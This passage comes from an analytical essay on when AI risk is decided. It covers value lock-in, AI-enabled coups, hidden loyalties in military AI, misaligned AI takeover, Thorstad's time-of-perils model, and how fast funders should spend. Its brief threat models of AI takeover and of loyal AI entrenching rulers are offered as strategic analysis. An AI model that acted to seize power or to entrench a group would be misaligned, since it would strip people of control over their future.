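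Values could persist even if no particular regime did, and MacAskill thinks this matters more than whether a regime lasts. If people can choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and eventually those of their children, one generation's moral opinions may become permanent even in a free country. Parents and companies would only have to do what seemed right to them at the time. A regime could also last forever while values kept changing, if its constitution protected elections and little else.

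A distribution of resources can outlast the regime that created it. Russia's territory grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of its better military technology. The tsars who conquered that land and the communists who replaced them are gone, but Russia is still powerful largely because of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the same could happen with other star systems. Defending a star system seems to be much easier than attacking one. If so, whoever arrives first will keep it, regardless of their beliefs or form of government.

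These kinds of lock-in would need different remedies. For example, elections might protect a country from a permanent ruler, but they would not determine who owns the asteroids.

### Would rivals keep the balance?

A permanent regime seems to require a world without rivals, but there are now several great powers and at least as many leading AI companies. If one of them began to pull ahead, the others could catch up, form alliances or threaten war.

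Whether they could catch up depends on how economies grow. If two countries grow by the same percentage every year, one that starts at 90% of the other's size stays at 90%. But AI might make bigger economies grow faster, since they can build more AI researchers and robots. In a simple model where each country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy, the smaller country falls from 90% of the larger one's output to 47% by the time the larger one has grown tenfold, and to about 8% by the time it has grown a hundredfold. It falls behind only because it started smaller. Nobody knows whether growth would accelerate like this, or for how long, and the calculation assumes that the smaller country can't copy the leader's technology.

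MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might agree now that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think both sides should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. If a country values resources in proportion to the square root of its share, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 on a scale where owning everything is worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.2. A leader who wanted only supremacy would still gamble, and a country that expects to win will find the agreement less attractive. The two sides would also have to agree before either wins, because the winner would have no selfish reason to share.

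Even a lasting balance of power wouldn't rule out lock-in. MacAskill points out that a country could lock in a constitution at home and then keep its share of world power indefinitely, particularly if defence became much easier than attack. Two rivals could also have their military AI enforce a treaty that neither could later escape. But a balance of power does provide variety, so if one country locks in something terrible, the others don't have to live under it.

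### Would institutions decay?

History gives the most natural reason to doubt all this. Hitler's Reich was supposed to last a thousand years and lasted 12. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquerors and their local allies destroyed it. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must have a chance of failing in any one year below about 1 in 1.4 million, and no government in history has come near that.

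MacAskill replies that a long period of change doesn't show that change will continue, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably until it settles. This shows only that lock-in is consistent with the historical record. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a better reply by examining what brought down past regimes and whether it would still apply. Foreign powers invaded them, but a world government would have no foreign neighbours. Automated forces would not rebel or stand aside, as soldiers did. New technology also favoured new values, as when farming made hierarchies more useful, but an already dominant regime could survive such changes, and eventually there might be little left to invent.

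Rulers also died, and their successors often wanted something else. One analyst cited by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman considered succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Another found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The second finding suggests that ending aging alone would not keep most dictators in power much longer, because something else would soon remove them. A permanent regime would have to deal with nearly every cause of failure at once. Lock-in is therefore much harder than a coup, although a single institution with obedient AI might achieve it.

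New generations might undo what their parents had locked in. Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If so, immortality or the ability to design one's successors would end it. He imagines Stalin living on as a computer program, with copies of himself filling every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, and others might face social pressure to give themselves an unshakeable horror of opinions their community rejects.

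Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that perhaps almost nobody would choose an institution whose goals they could never revise. They also allow that people who thought about ethics for long enough might come to want much the same thing, in which case early choices would matter less, at least for institutions that allowed further reflection. But lock-in doesn't require anyone to choose permanence at the start. A government that wanted to survive the turmoil of rapid AI progress might make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to become stable for a few centuries, without any single step looking like a decision about the next million years.

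Another objection accepts that lock-in could have lasting effects but doubts their importance. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds MacAskill's arguments for lasting effects surprisingly robust, but says he gives no evidence that those effects would predictably make the future better or worse. Lock-in might narrow the range of possible futures without changing their average value. MacAskill's best answer is that anyone who fears an AI takeover already judges some lasting futures to be worse than others. Misaligned AI would probably build its own civilisation, so people who think a takeover would be bad in the long run must believe that this civilisation would be worse than ours. It would be odd to trust that judgement but have no opinion about a future ruled by immortal dictators like Stalin. The objection is much stronger for less extreme cases, such as which of two fairly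 decent constitutions the world adopts.

### When lock-in is good, and when safety measures cause it

Some things may be worth locking in forever. Most people would like a permanent ban on slavery or on weapons that could end civilisation. *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in something worse. The paper leans towards institutions that resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

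Permanently protecting basic rights is a sensible aim, but even basic rights can go wrong when circumstances change. If some AI systems deserve political rights, for example, extending "one person, one vote" to them would give most of the power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. A constitution written in 2030 that permanently granted or denied AI systems the vote might be a disaster. Also, an AI system that can defend free elections for a million years can prevent them for just as long if it is given a different goal.

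Measures against misaligned AI can also create the conditions for a power grab. Plan A might well prevent a disaster, but it would give a few American and Chinese officials control of the world's most important technology. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities are a sensible precaution against misuse, but they leave those abilities with fewer people. Surveillance can find dissidents as easily as it can find terrorists and people plotting a coup.

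To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 10% and the risk that a small group seizes lasting power, given no AI takeover, is 2%. The total risk is then 11.8%. If strict central control halves the first risk but raises the second to 8%, the total rises to 12.6%. If it raises the second only to 4%, the total falls to 8.8%. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is may still disagree about central control, simply because they differ on how far they trust governments or on whether courts and legislatures could keep a check on the people in charge.

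Wide access also carries risks, as the discussion of misuse showed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* favours giving as many people as possible access to superintelligent advice while withholding especially dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons. This is harder than it sounds, because anyone who can withhold dangerous knowledge from everybody can probably withhold other knowledge too.

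### What else alignment leaves undone

MacAskill and Moorhouse list a range of what they call grand challenges that would remain even if alignment were solved, several of which have little to do with anyone seizing power. They reject the common assumption that people will either lose control forever or use aligned AI to solve all their other problems.

| Challenge | What people would still have to deal with | Why it may not be able to wait |
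|---|---|---|
| Destructive technologies | New weapons, some of them cheaper to use than to defend against | They may arrive before AI that can manage them |
| Digital minds | Which AI systems can suffer, and what rights they should have | Early laws and habits may be hard to reverse |
| Space | Who may claim resources beyond the Earth | Countries may agree on new rules within a few years |
| Competition | Countries that take risks or ignore ethics may grow faster | Cautious countries may lower their own standards to keep up |
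| Public reasoning | AI that persuades people of falsehoods, and people who stop listening even to good arguments | AI may mislead people before it can help them govern such AI |

An aligned superintelligence could help with every row of the table, but much of the work has to happen at human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice.

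Leaders might have excellent AI advisers in such a crisis, but they might be slow to trust the advice, or listen only when they already agreed with it. Even now, officials in some sensitive posts can't easily use the best models. Superintelligence also can't shorten a president's term, so the people in charge when it arrives will be those voters and boards chose some years earlier.

Some of these problems can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect machines that build things atom by atom and technology for reshaping human preferences to come late in the process, and they see limited value in preparing for them now. For these problems, the common view that aligned AI will handle them seems about right.

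### How soon each could happen

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people could probably use AI to seize power before an AI could take over by itself, because an AI working for a president or a general starts with that person's money, authority and supporters, while a misaligned AI has to acquire its own. An AI of intermediate ability might be enough for such a seizure. If the plotters succeeded, a later and more capable AI couldn't simply restore the balance, because they would control that one too.

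If so, the danger of a coup begins inside the supposed window, perhaps before AI has finished taking over AI research. It would be greatest during any months when one group had a large lead. It might fall later if access spread, or if governments learned to check their AI systems for hidden loyalties. It could also stay high for as long as armies relied on software that someone might subvert.

Locking in values would probably take longer. A regime would need AI that stays loyal for generations, which may not exist when human-level AI first appears. It would also have to eliminate its rivals or reach a lasting agreement with them. MacAskill expects many of the necessary technologies to arrive within years or decades of AGI, and thinks it reasonably likely that one power will dominate the world in that period. Settling space would take longer still. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of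 light could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade, but would reach most of the reachable galaxies only after some 30 billion years. The rules for dividing up space might still be decided before the first probe left.

The risk of lock-in may be spread over a long period. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance were 0.1% a year, the probability would be about 1% in any given decade, 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. The risk would be concentrated around the arrival of human-level AI only if the yearly chance were much higher then than later.

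MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the long-term future turns out to be, mostly through things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. That is an unusually large share for one century, but it would leave two-thirds of the variance to later centuries.

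## Does the first transition settle what happens later?

People who hold the single-window view can reply to nearly every objection so far by arguing that even if harm comes late or slowly, the outcome will already be fixed by then. In their view, whoever or whatever holds power after the transition to advanced AI will deal with everything that follows. If a misaligned AI holds power, people can't protect themselves from anything, but responsible people with aligned AI can handle pandemics, lost jobs and new generations of AI as they come.

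The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe in a way that suits this reply. Kasirzadeh quotes a passage in which Ord reserves the term for a single event, rather than several events that are bad in total, and calls such a catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". But a definition can't show that real dangers take this form. For a slow decline, it implies only that the catastrophe happens on the day recovery becomes impossible, which might be 30 years after the first human-level AI.

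The reply holds only if somebody comes out of the transition with enough power to control later events, and if how they will use that power is already largely determined.

### Whether failure at alignment makes other work pointless

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects a similar position, which it calls the "all or nothing" view. One reader objected that if anyone builds superintelligence, the chance of an AI takeover is about 90%, and that the other challenges matter only if people stay in control. Moorhouse answered that a danger doesn't deserve all the effort just because it would ruin everything else. He pointed out that a fatal car crash would ruin a wedding, but couples don't spend nearly all their wedding money on car safety. The reader replied that a takeover, unlike a fatal crash, is likely.

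Work on the other challenges helps only if there is no takeover. It is therefore worth about a tenth as much to someone who puts the risk of takeover at 90% as to someone who puts it at 1%, since the first expects it to help in 10% of cases and the second in 99%. A neglected problem could still be worth working on if the same effort produced ten times as much progress there as elsewhere.

The reader's stronger argument was that if the only way to prevent a takeover is not to build superintelligence, then preventing one would also remove the other problems. This is true of problems that only superintelligence would create, such as a race to claim distant star systems, but not of misuse or job losses caused by weaker systems.

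This exchange is about what happens if alignment fails, but the early-settlement reply also depends on a claim about what happens if alignment succeeds. A misaligned superintelligence might make all other work useless, but it doesn't follow that an aligned one would make that work unnecessary.

### Testing the reply against each danger

The reply is weakest for misuse of AI that is below human level. An engineered pandemic in 2029 might kill millions of people before anyone held the power that is supposed to determine what happens later. If civilisation recovered, its long-run future might still depend on the later transition, so the reply could still hold as a claim about existential catastrophe alone. After the transition, a dominant government with aligned AI could perhaps stop most attacks, if it chose to.

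Gradual disempowerment casts doubt on the assumption that anyone would hold enough power. If no single company or government can stop the process, the transition might leave millions of obedient AI systems and nobody able to steer their combined effect. The reply fits Davidson's scenario better. If a few dozen well-advised leaders control most advanced AI, the outcome may depend on whether they agree on limits in the first few years.

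The reply holds for successor alignment only if later generations of AI inherit their flaws from the first. If new training methods keep creating new flaws, early success doesn't guarantee that later generations will be aligned. People could also lose their influence before the outcome is fixed. For example, they might be unable to check alignment research after the third generation, even though their survival still depended on whether the fifth noticed a flaw in the sixth.

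Lock-in fits the reply best, because locking something in settles it. But lock-in does not have to happen during the first transition. Several powers might emerge from that transition with aligned AI and remain rivals for decades before one of them won or they signed a permanent treaty. The important choices would then come in a second transition, which might have little to do with how capable AI was.

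| Danger | When the harm falls | When the outcome is fixed | When people lose influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of weaker AI | Within weeks or months of an attack, possibly before human-level AI | For one attack, when containment fails; for the continuing threat, perhaps never | Developers lose most of theirs when a model's parameters become public; others keep theirs while they can improve defences |
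| Gradual disempowerment | Over years or decades | When people can no longer take work and power back | Bit by bit, and earlier for workers than for owners and leaders |
| Successor alignment | When a misaligned generation acts | In the first generation if flaws are inherited; otherwise again with each generation | When nobody can check the research, possibly before the outcome is fixed |
| Lock-in | For as long as the regime or values last | When one power wins or rivals make a permanent agreement | At once for most people; the rulers may keep theirs |

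The share of catastrophic risk that falls in the transition depends on how likely the transition is to leave behind a protector, meaning a government or AI that is able and willing to prevent every later catastrophe. As a rough calculation, suppose the transition carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and, if it goes well but leaves no protector, the later risk is 30%. If a transition that goes well has a 90% chance of producing a protector, the total risk is about 18%, and 85% of it falls in the transition. If the chance is 50%, the total is about 28%, and just over half falls in the transition. If the chance is 10%, the total is about 38%, and about two-fifths falls in the transition.

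Even then, the transition would affect the later risk. Each ten percentage points added to the chance of getting a protector would reduce the total risk by about 2.6 points, so decisions made during the transition can be very important even if they don't settle everything.

### The last chance to turn back

Any irreversible decline has to pass a point of no return, because people could recover at the beginning and can't at the end. A defender of the reply might point this out, but it doesn't follow that decisions made at that point matter more than earlier ones.

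Suppose a country has ten chances to take work back from AI, one every few years. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and one success is enough. All ten fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 10.7%. If better preparation doubled the chance of success to 40% on any one attempt, whether the first or the last, the probability that all ten fail would drop to 0.8^9 × 0.6, or about 8.1%.

The tenth attempt would be decisive only if the first nine had failed, and at the start the chance of that was only about 13%. People who reached that point would be right to feel that everything depended on the tenth attempt, but someone preparing in advance would have no reason to favour it over the first.

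In practice the chances would not be equal. Recovery would probably become more expensive as people lost skills and closed offices. If it cost 1% of a country's annual output at first, and the cost doubled every three years, it would reach 50% after about 17 years. If that was the most the country could bear, recovering at the last possible moment would cost 50 times as much as it would have at first. But the danger would be clearer by then, and better technology might help. Which effect is larger depends on the case, and the existence of a point of no return doesn't determine it.

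People might also fail to recognise that point when it came. Kasirzadeh suggests that researchers could use past trends, expert judgement and continuous monitoring to set critical thresholds for accumulating AI harms, but does not say where those thresholds lie. A funder who waited for the last recoverable moment could easily miss it.

### Thorstad's argument

If the first transition settles what happens later, and settles it well, getting through it is enormously valuable. The size of that value depends on the risks that remain afterwards. David Thorstad used this point to challenge people who think both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. He made the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and developed it in *High risk, low reward*.

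Thorstad starts with a simple model due to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, no existential catastrophe leaves survivors, and extinct humanity has no further value. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like ours. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

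If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later centuries, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the expected future after it, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, whatever the level of risk.

With r = 20% and f = 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. Survivors can expect five centuries' worth of value, so this two-percentage-point reduction is worth 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century, because the same danger would return in the next.

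Reducing the risk is worth far more if the danger passes. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth an expected 1,000 centuries, and the same two-point reduction is worth 20. That gain is 200 times as large as before, entirely because the risk is lower in later centuries.

The high risk may also last for more than one century. If it lasts for N centuries and then falls to a lower level, s, the gain is

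fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The table uses this formula with the same r and f. Thorstad's own examples begin at two centuries.

| Centuries of 20% risk | Gain if later risk is 1% a century | Gain if it is 0.1% | Gain if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

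Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

He also relaxes the model's assumptions. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as the first, the gain with persistent 20% risk rises from 0.1v to 0.5v. If value grows with the square of N, the gain is 4.5v, and with the cube it is 60.5v. If every century is worth the same, but the risk is cut by a tenth in all of them instead of just this one, the gain is about 0.56v. In all these versions, the gain would be larger if the risk were lower. Most people expect the opposite, since a greater danger usually seems like a better reason to act.

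### Will the risk really fall?

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a short time of perils. One is that humanity will become wiser, but he finds no detailed account of how this would make extinction hundreds of times less likely. Another is that people will settle other planets, which would help against asteroids. But Ord puts all natural risks at only about 1 in 10,000 a century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a misaligned superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

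Thorstad takes an economic argument by Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can eventually drive risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model makes consumption the source of danger, while most people who fear extinction worry about new technology. Safety research can also be risky. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. And countries may spend too little on safety because each hopes the others will pay.

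The early-settlement reply is not among these. *High risk, low reward* sets aside, in a footnote, the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity that can manage existential risks. Thorstad thinks this raises too many questions to address in one paper. Whether AI would end the time of perils is the main question for the single-window view. Thorstad's model shows how much depends on the answer but provides no evidence for either answer.

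Readers of the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested reasons why the risk might fall and stay low. One expected it to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, because cheap sensors would detect pathogens, aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and automated police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Another thought that a second hostile AI would have little chance against a friendly one with a head start. If there is a 50% chance that such protection cuts the risk to 0.1% a century, and the risk otherwise stays at 20%, the gain in Thorstad's example is still about 10v.

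But this protection is very close to lock-in, and could serve a tyrant equally well. The 10v figure depends on every later century being as good as this one. If half of the protected futures were worth nothing, the figure would fall to about 5v. The argument also holds only if the friendly AI's successors stay friendly.

Another reply in the forum discussion treats survival as evidence of low risk. If humanity is still here after 79 more centuries, the risk was probably low for most of that time, so the expected risk for the century after that should be lower than it is for a century today. This is a good reason to reject a constant 20% as a forecast, but a weaker reason to think that acting now has great value.

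To see why, suppose humanity is equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where the risk is always 20% a century, or a safe one, where it is always 0.1%. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in either world, so the average gain is also 0.1v. Averaging the risk and the future separately gives a much larger, mistaken figure. The average risk is about 10%, and the average future is worth about 500 centuries because the safe world is likely to last so long, so cutting that risk by a tenth appears to gain about 5v. As another participant warned, this calculation combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other. The gain is large only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

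### How unlikely is too unlikely?

Another philosopher, Richard Yetter Chappell, thinks the time of perils doesn't have to be likely to matter. He argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that with so much uncertainty about the future, even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes should make a large difference to expected value.

The size of the gain depends on how far the risk would later fall. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk stays at 20% per century and gives a 1% chance to its falling to 0.1% after this century. The expected gain triples, from 0.1v to about 0.3v, but is not astronomical. If the 1% chance were of the risk falling to one in a million per century, the expected gain would be about 200v, but that is a stronger claim about the future and needs its own support.

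Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that people shouldn't assign a substantial probability to an implausible claim without extensive argument. He is right that "only 1%" can sound modest when it isn't. His paper shows that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive, but that isn't enough to put the probability of one far below 1%. The two sides begin with different views of what is implausible, and neither view should be accepted by default.

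Other critics dispute the numbers in the model. *Extinction risk and longtermism* says that even a constant risk might be far lower than the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed, and cites a suggestion that his figure was at least ten times too high. A risk ten times lower would make removing a given number of percentage points about ten times as valuable, but it wouldn't change the value of cutting the risk by a given fraction, which is fv at any level of risk. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that advanced technology might create enormous welfare in a short time, so the future could be worth a great deal even if humanity never became safe. This would weaken the case for treating a permanent drop in risk as essential.

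Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, partly shares this worry. Because so many new risks are appearing, he suspects that dealing with them one at a time won't be enough and that humanity won't last unless it finds a "game-changer". Supporters of the single-window view hope that aligned AI will be that game-changer.

The case for protecting people alive now doesn't depend on any of this. Thorstad allows that protecting them may be enough to justify the cost of some safety measures. For example, preventing a pandemic next year would save lives however long humanity survives.

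### The hinge of history

A more general question is when people have the most influence over the long-run future. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the "hinge of history". In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, William MacAskill argued that we probably don't. He asked when a given amount of resources would do the most good if people spent it directly. By this test, a dangerous century is not the hinge if people can do little about the danger.

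MacAskill first argues that, before we look at any evidence, this century is very unlikely to be the most influential. If humanity lasts a million years, only one of its 10,000 centuries can be the most influential. To raise the probability for this century from 1 in 10,000 to one-half, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as likely if this century were the most influential as if it were not. He also argues that people's ability to shape the future has grown with their knowledge. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have had little idea how, and people in later centuries will probably know much more than we do.

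The paper discusses two views that would place us at or near the hinge, the time of perils and the lock-in of values, and the early-settlement reply draws on both. Influence can't keep growing once the outcome is fixed. The possibility of the outcome becoming fixed also changes the starting probability that this century is the most influential. Suppose each century has a 1% chance of fixing the outcome, if it isn't already fixed, and the century that fixes it is the most influential. The chance that it is this century is then 1%, a hundred times MacAskill's starting figure, and the chance is lower for each later century.

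Even a high probability that this century is the most influential would not show which of its years matter most. The most influential decade could be the one when human-level AI arrives, an earlier one when governments can still agree on rules, or a later one when rival powers divide what they have gained.

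## Should money and labour be spent now or held for crunch time?

Funders and researchers have to decide when to act without knowing which years will matter most. The single-window view favours saving money and labour for crunch time, but even people who hold it have reasons to spend some now.

### Work that can wait and work that can't

Toby Ord set out the main considerations in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. The reason he gives for waiting is that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was larger, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway.

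Other considerations favour starting early. A field heading the wrong way should change course before it has gone far. People who train early have longer to use their skills. Early recruits can bring in others, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Some work also has "serial depth": each stage has to wait for the one before, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure how much serial depth mattered, because the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most.

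The number of research steps that must be done in order matters more if the window is short. Suppose a line of research has six such steps that would each take people a year, and AI cuts each one to two months. Researchers who started at the beginning of a 12-month window would need all of it to finish. If they had completed three steps before the window opened, they would have six months left to use the results.

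In 2014, Ord concluded that people should begin with recruitment, training and strategy, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he recommended this order of work for "the next decade". That decade ended in 2024, and Cotra now expects AI to outperform the best human experts in the early 2030s. By Ord's reasoning, much of the case for postponing specific research no longer applies.

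Donors also learn less by waiting if everyone waits. A participant in the discussion of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* suspected that donors will be wiser in a year mainly because of what people do and learn in the meantime. Money held for later can also be nearly useless if it is held in the wrong form. One donor in the same discussion had put money into a donor-advised fund, an account for giving to charities, and later decided that the best opportunities were ones the fund could not support.

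Labour is harder to save than money. A year that a researcher doesn't use is gone, so the nearest equivalent to investment is training. Suppose two years of training make someone 1.5 times as productive. The training pays off only if their work would remain useful for more than six years from the start of training, which is close to the time Cotra's forecast allows. This calculation leaves out any special value that trained people might have in supervising AI.

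In *Broad Timelines*, Ord later argued that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the field's portfolio of work than for one person's plans. Some people can therefore prepare for a distant date while others act as if the transformation were three years away.

### A model of how fast to spend

The most detailed attempt to calculate a spending rate is by Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In their model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder divides it between research, influence over how AI is developed, and investment. With their best guesses for the main parameters, the equations are roughly

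dM/dt = rM − x − z

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c·z^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25I

M is money, R is the stock of research and I is the stock of influence. The funder spends x a year on research and z on influence, and the rest grows at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Returns diminish sharply because the exponents are small, so doubling the research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Research goes out of date slowly, but influence loses half its value in under three years because the companies that funders know best may fall behind. The factor c shrinks as more groups compete for influence.

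Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, P. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−k(P − P₀))),

where P₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds and k sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The funder chooses a schedule to maximise ∫p(t)Q(t)e^(−0.02t)dt, where p(t) describes how likely AGI is to arrive at each time. The last factor is a 2% yearly discount for other disasters that might make the work useless.

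Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time. The table gives the approximate spending rates they found best for 2022 to 2030.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

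A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near but slower spending if it is far off. Because success follows an S-shaped curve, a funder far down the flat part gains little from a small improvement. If there is time, the funder does better to let the money grow until it can pay for a large one.

These percentages deserve little trust. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook, who estimated them, wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". When he later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best fixed spending rate was only 4–6% a year. The best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

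The model also contains mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One concerns the "fire alarm", an optional feature in which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend part of the remaining money before then. The exponent on research spending is 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, which makes the results depend on the units of money when they shouldn't. For a budget of $100 million a year, spending after the alarm is about a third as productive as before if the modeller counts in millions of dollars, but only a hundredth as productive in dollars. The rates in the table assume no alarm, so this mistake doesn't affect them, but it casts doubt on the finding that a six-month alarm improved the funder's prospects by 36%.

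A deeper problem is that Cook and Corlouer assumed money would buy little extra research after the alarm, because they expected panic, secretive laboratories and research that only a few insiders could do. With their exponent of 0.05, doubling the research budget would produce only about 3.5% more research. Cotra expects nearly the opposite, because funders could buy huge amounts of AI labour. If she is right and funders get a warning, the rates in the table are probably too high.

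The assumption of a single funder also matters, because real funders each control only part of the money and respond to one another. One may hold back because it expects the others to spend, or spend because it expects them to save, so the best schedule for the whole field is a poor guide for any one donor.

A simpler model gives lower rates. Its funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will come or how much research will be enough. Everyone dies if the research falls short; otherwise, the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things. Spending peaks at around 3% a year if the median date for AGI is about 30 years away, and is about 5% a year for the first decade if the median is ten years away. The recommended rate was much higher in an earlier version that gave no value to leftover money. In both models, the recommended rate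 is usually higher when AGI is likely to come sooner, but it depends heavily on what money is worth after the danger has passed.

Cook and Corlouer built a second model that matches the idea of crunch time more closely. The funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, trust and trained people, and can use them up to do direct work that soon loses its value. With a median AGI date of 2030, the funder should use 5–10% of the stock a year at first. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it should use no more than about 3% a year at first, with use peaking around the time AGI is expected. But paying to train a researcher adds to the stock in this model, so even a funder saving for crunch time might be spending a lot of money.

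### Spending since 2022

A reserve that depends on one company can disappear before anyone spends it. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion held by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. More than half of it, $17 billion, was the estimated fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks later. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she made 50 grants in about six weeks as part of an emergency programme for people whose FTX funding had fallen through.

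Spending has since risen quickly. Cotra's former employer, the funder Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. These sums don't show what share of its donors' wealth it is using, since $1 billion a year is 5% of $20 billion but 2% of $50 billion.

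Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, gives two main reasons for the increase. She thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. She also expects a wave of new donors, and wants organisations to be ready to use their money well. Organisations need time to hire and make plans, so she thinks money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

But she also says the main limit on Coefficient Giving's impact is staff time. Extra money does less good now if nobody is free to assess proposals or run new projects. This could be a reason to save the money, or to spend it on training more people to do this work.

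### Buying AI labour

The strongest argument for a reserve is that AI might soon do the work funders now pay people to do. In her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. She thought AI might be better than most of the researchers on those salaries in a few years, and that most of the money should then pay for access to AI models or rent the chips to run them. Wiblin described the extreme version, in which a funder holds billions of dollars in reserve and spends them very quickly at crunch time.

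The change has begun for some tasks. At the hourly rates in Chen and colleagues' experiment, $1 million buys 250,000 hours of work from AI agents but fewer than 7,000 from people. The comparison may not hold for research that people find hard to judge, so funders will probably switch at different times for different kinds of work.

Cotra would therefore have funders prepare gradually. They could record AI spending separately from other grants, ask the groups they fund to keep testing how much of their work AI can do, and move money towards fields where AI proves strong, such as mathematical research. A funder that spends 5% of its grants on AI labour today and wants to spend 50% in six years would have to raise that share by nearly half every year.

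The first obstacle to holding money for crunch time is that AI labour may become much more expensive. During an intelligence explosion, an AI company could use its chips to train a better model, so it might charge outsiders a high price to use them. Cotra suggests hedging against this by owning assets that gain value when computing becomes expensive, such as the chips themselves or shares in Nvidia, which designs most of them. If the price of AI labour rose fivefold while AI shares tripled, a reserve in shares would buy three-fifths of what it buys today, and a reserve in cash only a fifth. But if AI shares fell by 80% in a crash, a fund that relied on them would have little left for the people it still had to pay.

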